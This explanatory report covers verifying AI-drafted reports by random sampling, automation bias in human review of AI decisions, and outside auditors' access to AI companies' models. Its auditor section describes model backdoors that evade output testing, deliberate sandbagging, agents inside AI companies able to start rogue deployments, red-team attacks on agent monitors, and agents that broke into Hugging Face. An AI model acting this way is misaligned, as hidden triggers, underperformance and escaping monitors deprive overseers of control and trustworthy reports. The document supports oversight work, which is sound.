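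The client could probably have caught this before publication. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that on 1 July, three days before the final report, an official sent Deloitte a list of "formatting issues" that included broken links in 11 footnotes. Most of those links just had a stray space in the address, which gave no reason to suspect that sources had been invented. But the official was already going through the footnotes and could have looked up a few of the books.

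After the story broke, someone checked the references one by one. In the first 44 footnotes of one of the two documents Deloitte had delivered, the checker marked references in 12 footnotes for review and could not find the source in four. Some of the 12 had only a wrong date, and a missing source may be an old web page rather than an invention. Still, an official who spent perhaps an afternoon looking up 20 of those 44 footnotes at random before accepting the document would have had a 92 percent chance of picking at least one of the four with untraceable sources.

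The same check marked several references to interview records as accurate, noting that Deloitte held them on file. The public cannot confirm these references. This matters because Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings or recommendations. Deloitte may be right, since much of its work was analysing computer code, but readers who have found invented books in the footnotes have good reason to doubt evidence they cannot see.

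Some governments have responded through their contracts. Newfoundland and Labrador, a Canadian province, had false citations in two reports, one from Deloitte Canada. Bidders there must now declare whether they intend to use AI, and the province can audit how they use it, according to CFJC Today's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026). The client can use these declarations to decide which reports to check most carefully, but they don't replace the checking.

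### How often errors reach a board

Deloitte's errors came to light only after publication, and many executives report similar cases. Workiva's *One in Four Executives Say AI Errors Have Reached External Audiences* (2026) reports a survey of 2,272 finance, risk and sustainability professionals in several regions, including 847 top executives. Of these executives, 26 percent said internal audits had found AI errors that had already reached board members or people outside the organisation. Yet 84 percent were at least somewhat confident in the accuracy of AI output that no person had reviewed. Accounting Today's *84% of execs trust AI is accurate* adds that this question was about an annual report and that 45 percent were very confident.

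Workiva sells software for producing traceable financial reports, so it has an interest in making companies worry about this. Its 26 percent is the share of executives who knew of such an error. The share of reports that contain one could be far lower or higher. A wrong page number might count the same as a wrong profit figure. On the other hand, the executives could report only errors that auditors had found, and some of the other 74 percent may work for organisations where nobody has looked for errors.

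*AI in the Audit Room* (Klokner, 2026) also observes that internal audit often finds AI errors after the output has reached the board, a regulator or the public. *Compliance teams failing to check their own AI outputs, says report* (Hodge, 2026), in the same trade publication, describes research in which compliance teams that skipped checks on AI output were nearly three times as likely to report a regulatory fine. As with ACFE's figures on data monitoring, the association may only reflect differences in how well the organisations are run.

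### Checking a sample of claims

The inspectors can check their 80-page draft with a procedure of four steps:

1. Link every factual claim to the exact passage that supports it.
2. Number the claims and draw a sample at random.
3. Read each passage, and enough of the text around it to see any qualifications, and decide whether the claim goes further than the evidence.
4. Draw a random sample of the records that the report does not cite, and read those too.

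The links take effort to produce, but they save more effort later. Rasheed and Banerjee (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that the main work in verifying an AI-written report is tracing which passage supports which sentence. They propose judging such reports by how much work a reader must do to audit them, how many claims have a link, whether the linked passages support the claims, and whether the report shows where its sources conflict. The Home Office's summaries, which had no references, would do badly by those standards even when they were accurate.

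The sample has to be random because readers naturally check the claims that surprise them and would pass over one like "Claimants find the phone assistant easy to use."

Suppose the report makes 1,000 factual claims, and the inspectors check 60 and find no errors. If 5 percent of all the claims were wrong, the chance of drawing 60 correct ones would be:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

If 5 percent of the claims were wrong, the chance of 60 random checks finding no errors would be just under 5 percent, so the inspectors can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 5 percent. In a report of this length, that still leaves room for nearly 50 errors. As with the agency's unflagged files, 300 clean checks would lower the limit to about 1 percent. Dividing three by the number of clean checks gives the approximate limit. At five minutes a claim, 60 checks take five hours and 300 take 25, so many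 overseers will settle for 60. They should then say that "probably fewer than one claim in 20 is wrong", and not call the report verified. They should also check every claim that supports a recommendation, since a random sample could easily miss the few that matter most.

If the inspectors find three errors in their 60 checks, the best estimate of the error rate is 5 percent, although it could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 percent. The 940 unchecked claims probably contain about 47 more errors. As well as correcting the three they found, the inspectors should go back to whoever produced the draft and find out what went wrong.

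AI could check all 1,000 claims far more cheaply, and it should be good at finding missing documents and misquoted figures. It may be worse at detecting overgeneralisation. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), AI models rated scientific conclusions, including sweeping ones like "patients benefit", more highly than laypeople and experts did. A checker with that tendency might not flag the line about claimants. The inspectors can test for this by planting a few exaggerated claims in a copy of the report, as the agency did when it tested its monitor with seeded cases.

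### Reading what the report left out

Suppose the AI tool cites 40 of the 400 records. Someone who reads every cited source in full will not have seen the other 360. If those include the transcripts of the 20 calls about reduced pay, that person will miss them even if all 1,000 claims pass the check. A check that starts from the citations covers only the records the tool selected. The method used by Singha Roy and colleagues has the same limit. If a cited document contains a qualification that the report left out, the method's sceptical agent can find it, but the agent does not look at documents the report never mentions.

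The fourth step deals with this. If the inspectors draw 60 of the 360 uncited records at random, they have about a 98 percent chance of finding at least one of the 20 calls. Finding one should be enough to make them look for others.

Checkers who are already thinking along the draft report's lines will not recognise the importance of something it left out. Someone who has just read that the payslip supported every refusal, for example, may treat a remark about reduced hours as a minor detail. It is better to give the 60 records to a colleague who has not seen the draft, ask for a list of what an overseer would want to know, and compare that list with the draft.

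A random sample can still easily miss something very rare, such as a claimant's threat of self-harm. For matters this serious, the inspectors should search all 400 records for relevant words and read every match.

Inspectors should make their own list of the records as they collect them, before any software has sorted them, and draw the sample from that list. The list must not come from the AI tool or from the agency under inspection. If the tool failed to open 50 files and listed only the ones it had read, the sample would exclude those 50 without anyone noticing.

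## Keeping human review of AI findings effective

At the benefits agency, an officer approves every decision that the AI assistant drafts, and reviewers follow up the files that the AI monitor flags. People are formally in charge at both points, but whether they catch mistakes depends on what they do in the few minutes or seconds before they sign.

### How a signature outlasts the checking

In his first week, a new officer might check each draft against the payslip and the call transcript. Nearly all the drafts are right. After reading 5,000 of them and finding perhaps 25 mistakes, he reasonably expects the next to be right too, so he reads faster. His supervisor is unlikely to notice, because the same name appears in the file however carefully he checked the draft.

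This is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two forms of it: people follow bad advice, or they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. An officer who approves the cleaner's refusal shows the first form, and a reviewer who never opens her file because the monitor gave it a risk score of only 12 shows the second.

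The agency's arrangements encourage both. Reading 100,000 drafts for ten minutes each would take more than 16,000 hours a month, or about 110 full-time officers. At 45 seconds each, eight or nine officers can sign them all. An officer who sees only the draft and the payslip also has no independent information, because the assistant based the draft on that payslip. If he no longer takes calls, he gradually forgets what claimants tend to leave out. He also gains little by disagreeing. He has to explain a rejection, and if it is wrong, the mistake is his alone, whereas an officer who approves a bad draft can blame the software.

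### Nine hundred hours of alerts

At the error rates assumed for the agency's monitor, it flags 5,375 files a month, and 400 of them contain bad decisions. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each file, the work takes about 900 hours:

5,375 × 10 minutes = 53,750 minutes ≈ 896 hours

A full-time employee has roughly 150 working hours a month, so the agency needs six reviewers. Suppose it hires two.

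| Staffing | Time per alert | Alerts read | Bad decisions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six reviewers | 10 minutes | 5,375 | 400 |
| Two reviewers who read carefully until their time runs out | 10 minutes | 1,800 | About 134 |
| Two reviewers who cover every alert | About 3 minutes 20 seconds | 5,375 | 400, but they will miss some |

The cleaner's call lasted nine minutes. At a normal speaking pace that is about 1,350 words, which most people need more than five minutes to read. Two reviewers who cover every alert don't have time to finish a transcript that long, and the only sign of the error is in the transcript.

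Skimming everything may still be better than reading a third of the alerts properly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted errors in short financial summaries and had an AI model check them by looking up lines in the companies' accounts. The model caught 32 percent of the defective summaries with one look-up, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. If people followed the same pattern, two reviewers who spent a third of the usual effort on every alert would find about 192 bad decisions, instead of the 134 they would find by reading a third of the alerts properly. But the test involved no people, and the model was fairly good at guessing which line to look up, whereas a reviewer who sees an ordinary payslip has no reason to open the transcript.

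Attention is harder to sustain because 93 percent of the 5,375 alerts are false, so a reviewer who dismissed them all unread would usually be right. Even people who try hard miss a larger share of problems when problems are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) calls this the prevalence effect and warns that adding reviewers may not cancel it out, because people who see the same mix of cases tend to make the same mistakes.

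Poor human review can limit the benefit of AI monitoring as much as poor detection by the AI. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated AI review of food benefits across the United States. The simulation assumed that the AI flagged 80 percent of the errors it was able to detect, and that reviewers corrected 80 percent of the real errors it flagged. When either rate fell to 60 percent and the other stayed at 80, 17 jurisdictions could reach the target using AI-directed review alone. Experiments on real reviewers give reason to doubt that they would correct 80 percent of the errors flagged.

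### When people trust AI too much or too little

Wrong AI suggestions can mislead even experts, though less often than inexperienced reviewers. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises, 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong in 12 of the 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

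Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). The 1,411 participants worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants for a job or loan 12 times, and was paid according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done in an earlier task.

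About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had advice from a "generic" AI that used both, strongly favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

Participants were equally likely to follow either AI. Those who decided alone favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it became a preference for men. Yet even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to *algorithm aversion*, which means giving a machine's advice too little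 weight, rather than to automation bias. For an overseer, participants' failure to distinguish between the two AIs is more worrying, because people who discount all advice equally will reject some good advice and still let some discrimination through.

Auditors can also give a machine too little weight, as Commerford and colleagues found in *Man Versus Machine* (2022). In the experiment, as described in a 2019 working version titled *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, 170 auditors from the Big Four firms assessed a fictional bank's reserve for bad loans. They all saw the same evidence from their own firm, which suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. Some read that the firm's human specialists had produced this evidence, and others read that its AI system had.

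The source of the contrary evidence mattered when the bank had calculated its own figure by a structured method using detailed market data. In that case, auditors proposed an average correction of $19.8 million if the evidence came from people, but only $11.2 million if it came from AI. When the bank had relied on its loan officers' judgement, the averages were $22.1 million and $19.9 million, a difference that was not statistically significant. A client that wants to hide a loss could therefore benefit from making its calculations look rigorous. The result is somewhat fragile because it depends on excluding 29 auditors who answered questions about the case wrongly. Only 4 percent of the participants had worked with AI on an audit, so auditors today may react differently.

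A later experiment by Ulla and Commerford, *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, found that auditors were more willing to rely on advice from algorithms that learn. According to Gies College of Business (2025), where Ulla teaches, how a firm describes a system's ability to learn affects how much people trust it. An audit firm could therefore change how much its staff rely on a tool without making the tool more accurate.

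The experiments suggest that people trust AI too much when its advice arrives before they have formed a view, is usually right and takes effort to check. They trust it too little when they already prefer another answer, when a competing human source seems reliable, or when they have seen it make mistakes. The agency's reviewers see about 12 false alerts for every real one, so they risk trusting the monitor too little. The officers risk trusting the assistant too much because its drafts are nearly always right.

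People are also poor judges of how well they are checking. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes had hidden defects. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a display meant to help reviewers by showing the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. If the benefits agency judged a new screen by asking officers whether they liked it, the agency could easily mistake confidence for better checking.

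### Green's case against relying on a human in the loop

Many governments treat a human reviewer as the main safeguard. Green collected 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding a token signature. Discretion often makes matters worse. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overrode an algorithm's recommendation to release a defendant, and judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white ones with the same risk score. In London, police officers judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations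 of an algorithm's advice are supposed to make review more meaningful, but they can lead people to trust the advice more even when it is wrong.

His other complaint is that a human signature protects leaders, who can adopt a poor system and blame whoever signs its output. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an obviously wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

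Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before an agency uses an algorithm, it would publish its case that the decision is suitable for an algorithm, that the algorithm is accurate and fair, and that people can oversee it as intended. To support the last claim, the agency would run experiments, first with laypeople and then with the staff who will oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, decides whether city departments may use surveillance technology. After approval, the agency would keep monitoring how staff use the algorithm.

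At the benefits agency, this would mean giving officers drafts with known errors before the assistant goes live. If they rejected only one bad draft in five, the agency could not count their signatures as a safeguard. It would have to improve the assistant, give officers more time or abandon the plan.

Green also distinguishes decisions by how much discretion they need. Comparing a payslip with an income limit needs very little, so a well-tested system could do most of that work under light supervision. Deciding whether to believe a claimant who says she has lost hours at work needs more discretion.

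### Designing the reviewer's job

Some replies to Green concern the evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on human oversight either tests people on artificial tasks or has no data. Results from such tasks may not apply to an office where staff know the work and face real consequences. But this objection does not show that human review works, and Green puts the burden of proving that it does on the agency.

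Some evidence is favourable. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of a risk tool's errors. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people who check whether a creditor has met the requirements for winning a case that the debtor never answered. With an AI tool that cited its evidence, they were 6 percent more accurate and more than 25 percent faster than people working alone. The study is a good argument for giving reviewers AI tools that cite their evidence. It is weaker evidence that reviewers can catch the AI's mistakes, because a tool that is usually right will raise average accuracy even if people accept everything it suggests.

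European law still relies on human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Like the Act's logging rules, the article will not apply to benefits systems until December 2027 at the earliest. The article sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy because it does not give an officer more than 45 seconds, and Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and explicit instructions to verify the machine's output.

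Gaube and colleagues agree that oversight can easily fail, but they treat this as a design problem. They would judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and would usually divide it among several people. At the agency, an officer would check individual drafts, an analyst would look for patterns over weeks or months, and a compliance officer would enforce the legal rules. This division would help with a mistake like the one in the cleaner's case, because the analyst could notice that refusals rose after the agency changed its payslip limit.

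In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) studied how experts experience overseeing AI. In their workshops, four groups of three had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they identified the AI's weaknesses or concentrated on borderline grades. The workshops did not establish that these approaches catch more errors, and an officer who read only borderline claims would miss the cleaner's refusal because it looked clear-cut.

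Another approach, drawn from democratic theory, is to build distrust into the reviewer's role. Constitutions limit terms, divide powers and allow appeals because people in office may be incompetent or self-interested, and these limits give citizens more reason to trust the government. The agency could similarly require reviewers to give written reasons for a sample of their approvals as well as for their rejections, and move them to other work after a fixed period. Reviewers could decide the most serious cases in pairs, though this would help less if both had seen the AI's draft first. Someone who had no part in buying the system could check the reviewers' results, and the agency could publish them.

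### Knowing enough to disagree

A reviewer with enough time and authority still needs to know the subject. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people keep their expertise by doing the work that AI now does for them. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may lose the ability to notice a missing clause. This is an opinion article with little direct evidence that office workers have lost skills in this way, but pilots are required to fly regularly without the autopilot because of the same danger.

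The article recommends similar practice for people who work with AI. The benefits agency could arrange this with little extra work, because someone has to read its random sample of unflagged files anyway. If officers took turns reading the sample without seeing any draft or score, they would stay in practice and the agency could measure what its monitor misses.

Some organisations never had the expertise to check AI's work. In October 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. Investigators found insects and filth, and learned that the company released its products without testing them for harmful microbes. According to FDA's *Warning Letter 320-26-58* (2026), dated 2 April, the company told investigators that it had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and master production records.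 It had not checked that these documents were accurate and met FDA's rules.

Purolea had also distributed drugs without process validation, evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should. When the investigators pointed this out, the company said it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent had never mentioned it. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that the letter to Purolea was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

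Purolea has stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for this work, FDA requires an authorised person from its quality unit to review and clear whatever an AI agent produces or recommends. That review would catch a wrong temperature or a garbled instruction. But a reviewer who didn't already know the law could check every line of the AI's procedures, find no errors and still not realise that validation was missing. FDA's advice to hire a qualified consultant deals with that problem more directly. The company's use of AI was also only one of many failings. For example, its quality unit had released drugs without first reviewing batch records.

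FDA learned about the AI agents because its investigators visited the plant and talked to the company. An inspector who read only the company's neatly written procedures might have judged it more favorably.

### Finding out whether reviewers still check

The most direct test is to give officers seeded cases, as the agency did with its monitor, and count how many each officer rejects. The agency has to stop any they miss before a letter goes out. As in the monitor's test, a few cases give only a rough estimate. An officer who catches six of ten could have a true catch rate from about 26 to 88 percent, so the agency should spread 100 or more seeded cases over a year. Seeding also makes errors seem less rare, which might counter the prevalence effect.

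The seeded errors need to be as subtle as real ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos after the researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts caught 44 percent of the wrong ratings and objected to 10 percent of the correct ones. They caught 55 percent of the ratings that were four points out, but only 29 percent of those that were two points out.

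Draft One, the police report tool, has two less demanding checks that a police force can switch on. One inserts absurd sentences into the draft and blocks the report until the officer removes them. One of Axon's examples is a spy network that turns out to be "a group of highly trained squirrels". The officer has to look at the text, but can find these sentences by skimming, without comparing any of the draft with the recording. Every finished report has passed this check, so a supervisor can't use it to tell which officers read carefully. A count of failed attempts would be more useful, but the guide's list of audit entries does not include one.

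The other check requires officers to change at least 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of the words. At the lowest setting, an officer with a 400-word draft has to change 40. Moving or deleting words counts, so he could meet the requirement by moving one short paragraph, without correcting anything. Filling in the gaps the tool has marked also counts, although he has to do that anyway. If the draft is already accurate, he must still change it. A force can also set the tool to warn officers who fall short but let them continue.

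Override statistics, which show how often people reject the AI's output, are easy to collect but can easily be misread. About ten of every 2,000 drafts at the benefits agency are wrong, so an officer who has rejected none of 2,000 has almost certainly missed some. But if an officer has rejected ten, all ten may have been sound. Green notes that some official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often, which gives staff a reason to disagree just to appear independent. The agency needs someone to re-examine a sample of both rejected and approved drafts.

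A very short review time can prove that an officer did not check a case properly, since nobody reads the transcript of a nine-minute call in 45 seconds. A longer time does not prove that he checked it, because he may have opened the file and done something else. A compulsory minimum time would encourage officers to do this.

Officers are least able to rely on the AI if they decide before seeing its view, and Green considers this one of the more promising ways to improve human review. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used this order in an identification task with members of the public and cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. Members of the public switched to follow wrong advice at a rate of 9.0 percent, and cadets at 3.9 percent. These rates are far below the error rates of the radiologists,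 who had the AI's suggestion beside the image, but the tasks are too different to attribute the gap to the order alone. The cadets were also reluctant to accept correct advice.

If officers at the benefits agency decided every claim before seeing the assistant's draft, the agency would lose most of the time it had saved. It could instead ask them to do this for one claim in 50, chosen at random. At ten minutes each, those 2,000 claims would take about 330 hours a month, the work of a little over two full-time officers. The officer would read the evidence, record a decision and only then open the draft. If the two differed, a colleague would settle the claim. An officer who reads the cleaner's remark about her hours before seeing the words "income above limit" is much more likely to ask for her March payslip.

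## Securing access for outside auditors

When the benefits agency measures how well its monitor, reports and officers perform, it is assessing itself. A legislature that wants someone independent to repeat the tests has to give that person access to the files, logs, staff and model. Much of this belongs to the supplier, which owes its duties to its shareholders, not to the agency's claimants. An *access right* entitles an auditor, by law or contract, to see systems, records or staff. Without one, an auditor sees only what the agency and its supplier choose to show.

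Most recent experience of negotiating such rights comes from AI companies that let outsiders examine their most powerful models. Those auditors look for different dangers, but the disputed terms are much the same as those a benefits agency would have to settle with its supplier.

### What each level of access can establish

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to fill the gap. The levels are meant for testing abilities such as helping with a cyberattack, but they also suit the agency's assistant.

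At the lowest level of access, the auditor can submit cases and switch safety filters off, but sees only the model's outputs, including its written reasoning. The company also provides basic information, including its standing instructions to the model and a list of its safeguards. This could be enough to explain the cleaner's refusal. The auditor would submit the cleaner's transcript and payslip, then change the date on the payslip and see whether the draft changed. The 60-day limit might also appear in the instructions.

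This auditor could not expose a false assurance that the model has no hidden behaviour. A model may have a *backdoor*, a trigger that makes it act differently on certain inputs. If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, an auditor who tries 10,000 random inputs has less than a 10 percent chance of encountering it. Charnock and colleagues report that methods based on outputs alone have been unreliable for finding backdoors.

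The middle level adds part of the model's internals and fuller information about how the company tests it. Suppose the auditor wants to know how consistently the assistant refuses a claim like the cleaner's. With outputs only, the auditor could run the claim 100 times and might get three drafts that grant it. The true rate could then plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 8.5 percent. With partial internals, the auditor can read the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. The model gives these as logarithms, so a value of −3.5 for "grant" converts to:

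e^−3.5 ≈ 0.03

One run gives the answer, 3 percent, but the method is this simple only if the draft states its decision before its reasons. The auditor can also train a copy of the model on new examples, which may reveal behaviour that ordinary questions do not.

At this level of access, an auditor might not detect a false claim that the company's "own tests found no serious problem", because the company describes its methods but doesn't hand over the full reports and transcripts. If it tested only with the safety filters on and didn't mention that, the auditor would have no record to check the description against.

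With the highest level of access, an auditor can watch and alter the model's internal calculations, and receives the complete test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data. This offers the best chance of catching sandbagging, the deliberate underperformance that METR suspected might leave no trace in a transcript. The evidence for this advantage comes from models that anyone can download. When Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried working with full access to a company's closed model.

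An auditor who knew everything about a model still couldn't detect a false claim that staff investigate every alert. The documents available at this level include the company's written rules for employees, but these don't prove that anyone followed them. To check the claim, the auditor needs records of what happened to each alert and a chance to question the people who handled them. Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers' intentions, makes a similar argument about AI companies in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. It adds that testing a finished model could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

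Access is of little use to auditors who don't have time to use it. Under the EU code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, but two outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week. Charnock and colleagues expect auditors with three weeks or less to find mainly obvious faults, because there isn't time to design new tests or repeat failed ones.

A benefits agency should probably negotiate for time and complete records before it asks for access to a model's internals. The cleaner's claim was refused because of a setting that the head of claims policy changed on 2 March, and access to the model's calculations would not reveal who changed it.

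### Terms that AI companies have accepted

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning and see non-public information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start small ones, but could not make them highly robust against the companies' defences.

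Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic went further in October and opened its internal systems to METR researchers. In its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic says there are six of these researchers and compares them to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

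OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. It covers four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study how models behave and work internally. Apollo Research and Transluce have published their terms in some detail, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively.

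| | METR's four-company exercise | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Four companies, one month | Six staff | Six staff, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What the auditor can reach | Best internal models, their reasoning, information on internal use | Employee-like access to internal systems | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
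| What the company can remove from the report | Any non-public information about itself | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the company can keep out of print altogether | Everything about itself, by leaving before it approved any disclosure | Nothing, since it has no veto | Remarks by staff that OpenAI won't confirm and Apollo Research can't establish independently | All results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

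### Choosing the scope

The company usually decides what the auditor will examine. Transluce can request more access as its work proceeds, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an announcement that METR will set its own priorities within a single OpenAI training run, the company's largest of its kind to date. Even if METR does excellent work on that run, it could learn nothing about the others.

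A narrow scope does the most harm when readers don't know how narrow it was. Transluce's partial remedy, a good one, is to publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If the benefits agency's supplier let an auditor examine only the offices with the fewest appeals, the legislature could at least see from a list of refused requests that other offices had been left out.

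The argument for letting auditors choose what to examine is that they may discover during the work where the problem lies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least once a quarter. The assessments would start with the monitoring of internal AI agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models. Continuous assessment also removes the company's chance to prepare for a visit.

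Short visits can still be productive if the auditor has access to internal systems. METR's *Updates* lists two three-week exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders attacked the systems each company uses to monitor its own agents. In both exercises, the outsiders found several previously unknown weaknesses. In October, METR proposed another test of OpenAI's monitors, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to it.

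### Reaching staff and records

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the November terms fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

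The restriction on staff conversations may do more damage than the missing messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, the assessors must tell OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, so the employee can't report a problem to them discreetly. Many of the employees whose tips exposed frauds in ACFE's survey would presumably have kept quiet if they had expected an auditor to tell their employer first.

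OpenAI answered that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

OpenAI also bars Apollo Research from publishing what it learns from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. There is a better argument for this rule, since an employee may be mistaken and a company shouldn't have to answer for every casual remark. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can disclose the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule still leaves the auditor in a weak position on anything that people remember but didn't record, like the cleaner's phone call before the agency began recording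 calls.

### Computing capacity and payment

An auditor with the right to read everything also needs enough computing capacity to do it. The benefits agency's call transcripts are far too long to read in full, so the auditor must run software over them. The agency will rightly refuse to let such sensitive transcripts leave its premises, so the auditor has to use the agency's or the supplier's computers. Without an agreed amount of capacity, the agency or the supplier could cause such long delays that the auditor can analyze only a small sample.

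OpenAI covers the computing costs of Transluce's pilot and provides devices and desks on site, but Transluce and its staff accept no payment. METR reports that several AI companies have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies measure use of their models. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, so losing a company's goodwill would harm it less than it would harm most evaluators.

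Yet METR says it depends on good relations with the companies. In the four-company exercise, this was one reason it let participants leave silently and set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, although they would help a legislator decide where to send inspectors. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing all this. This suggests that an auditor that refuses a company's money can still depend on the company's consent for future work.

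Goodfire's position at OpenAI is less clear. It will publish what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. A firm working on these terms can give a company valuable help, but overseers should treat it as an adviser and get an audit from someone else.

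Accountants have long dealt with this conflict, and AI is giving it a new form. In November 2026, the UK's FRC issued guidance on AI-derived insights and auditor independence. Software that reads all of a company's transactions for an audit may also reveal where the company overpays its suppliers or how it could collect its debts faster. Managers would like that information, but if they change their systems on the audit firm's advice, the firm will be checking its own advice the following year. At the benefits agency, an auditor who recommended a new payslip limit would be a poor choice to judge later whether the limit was fair.

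### Redaction and publication

Two METR reviews of the same Anthropic risk report, published 16 days apart, had very different terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the report, under terms that METR had accepted before the October announcement. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto it entirely. It did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is somewhat reassuring, but a veto can influence what an auditor writes even if it is never used.

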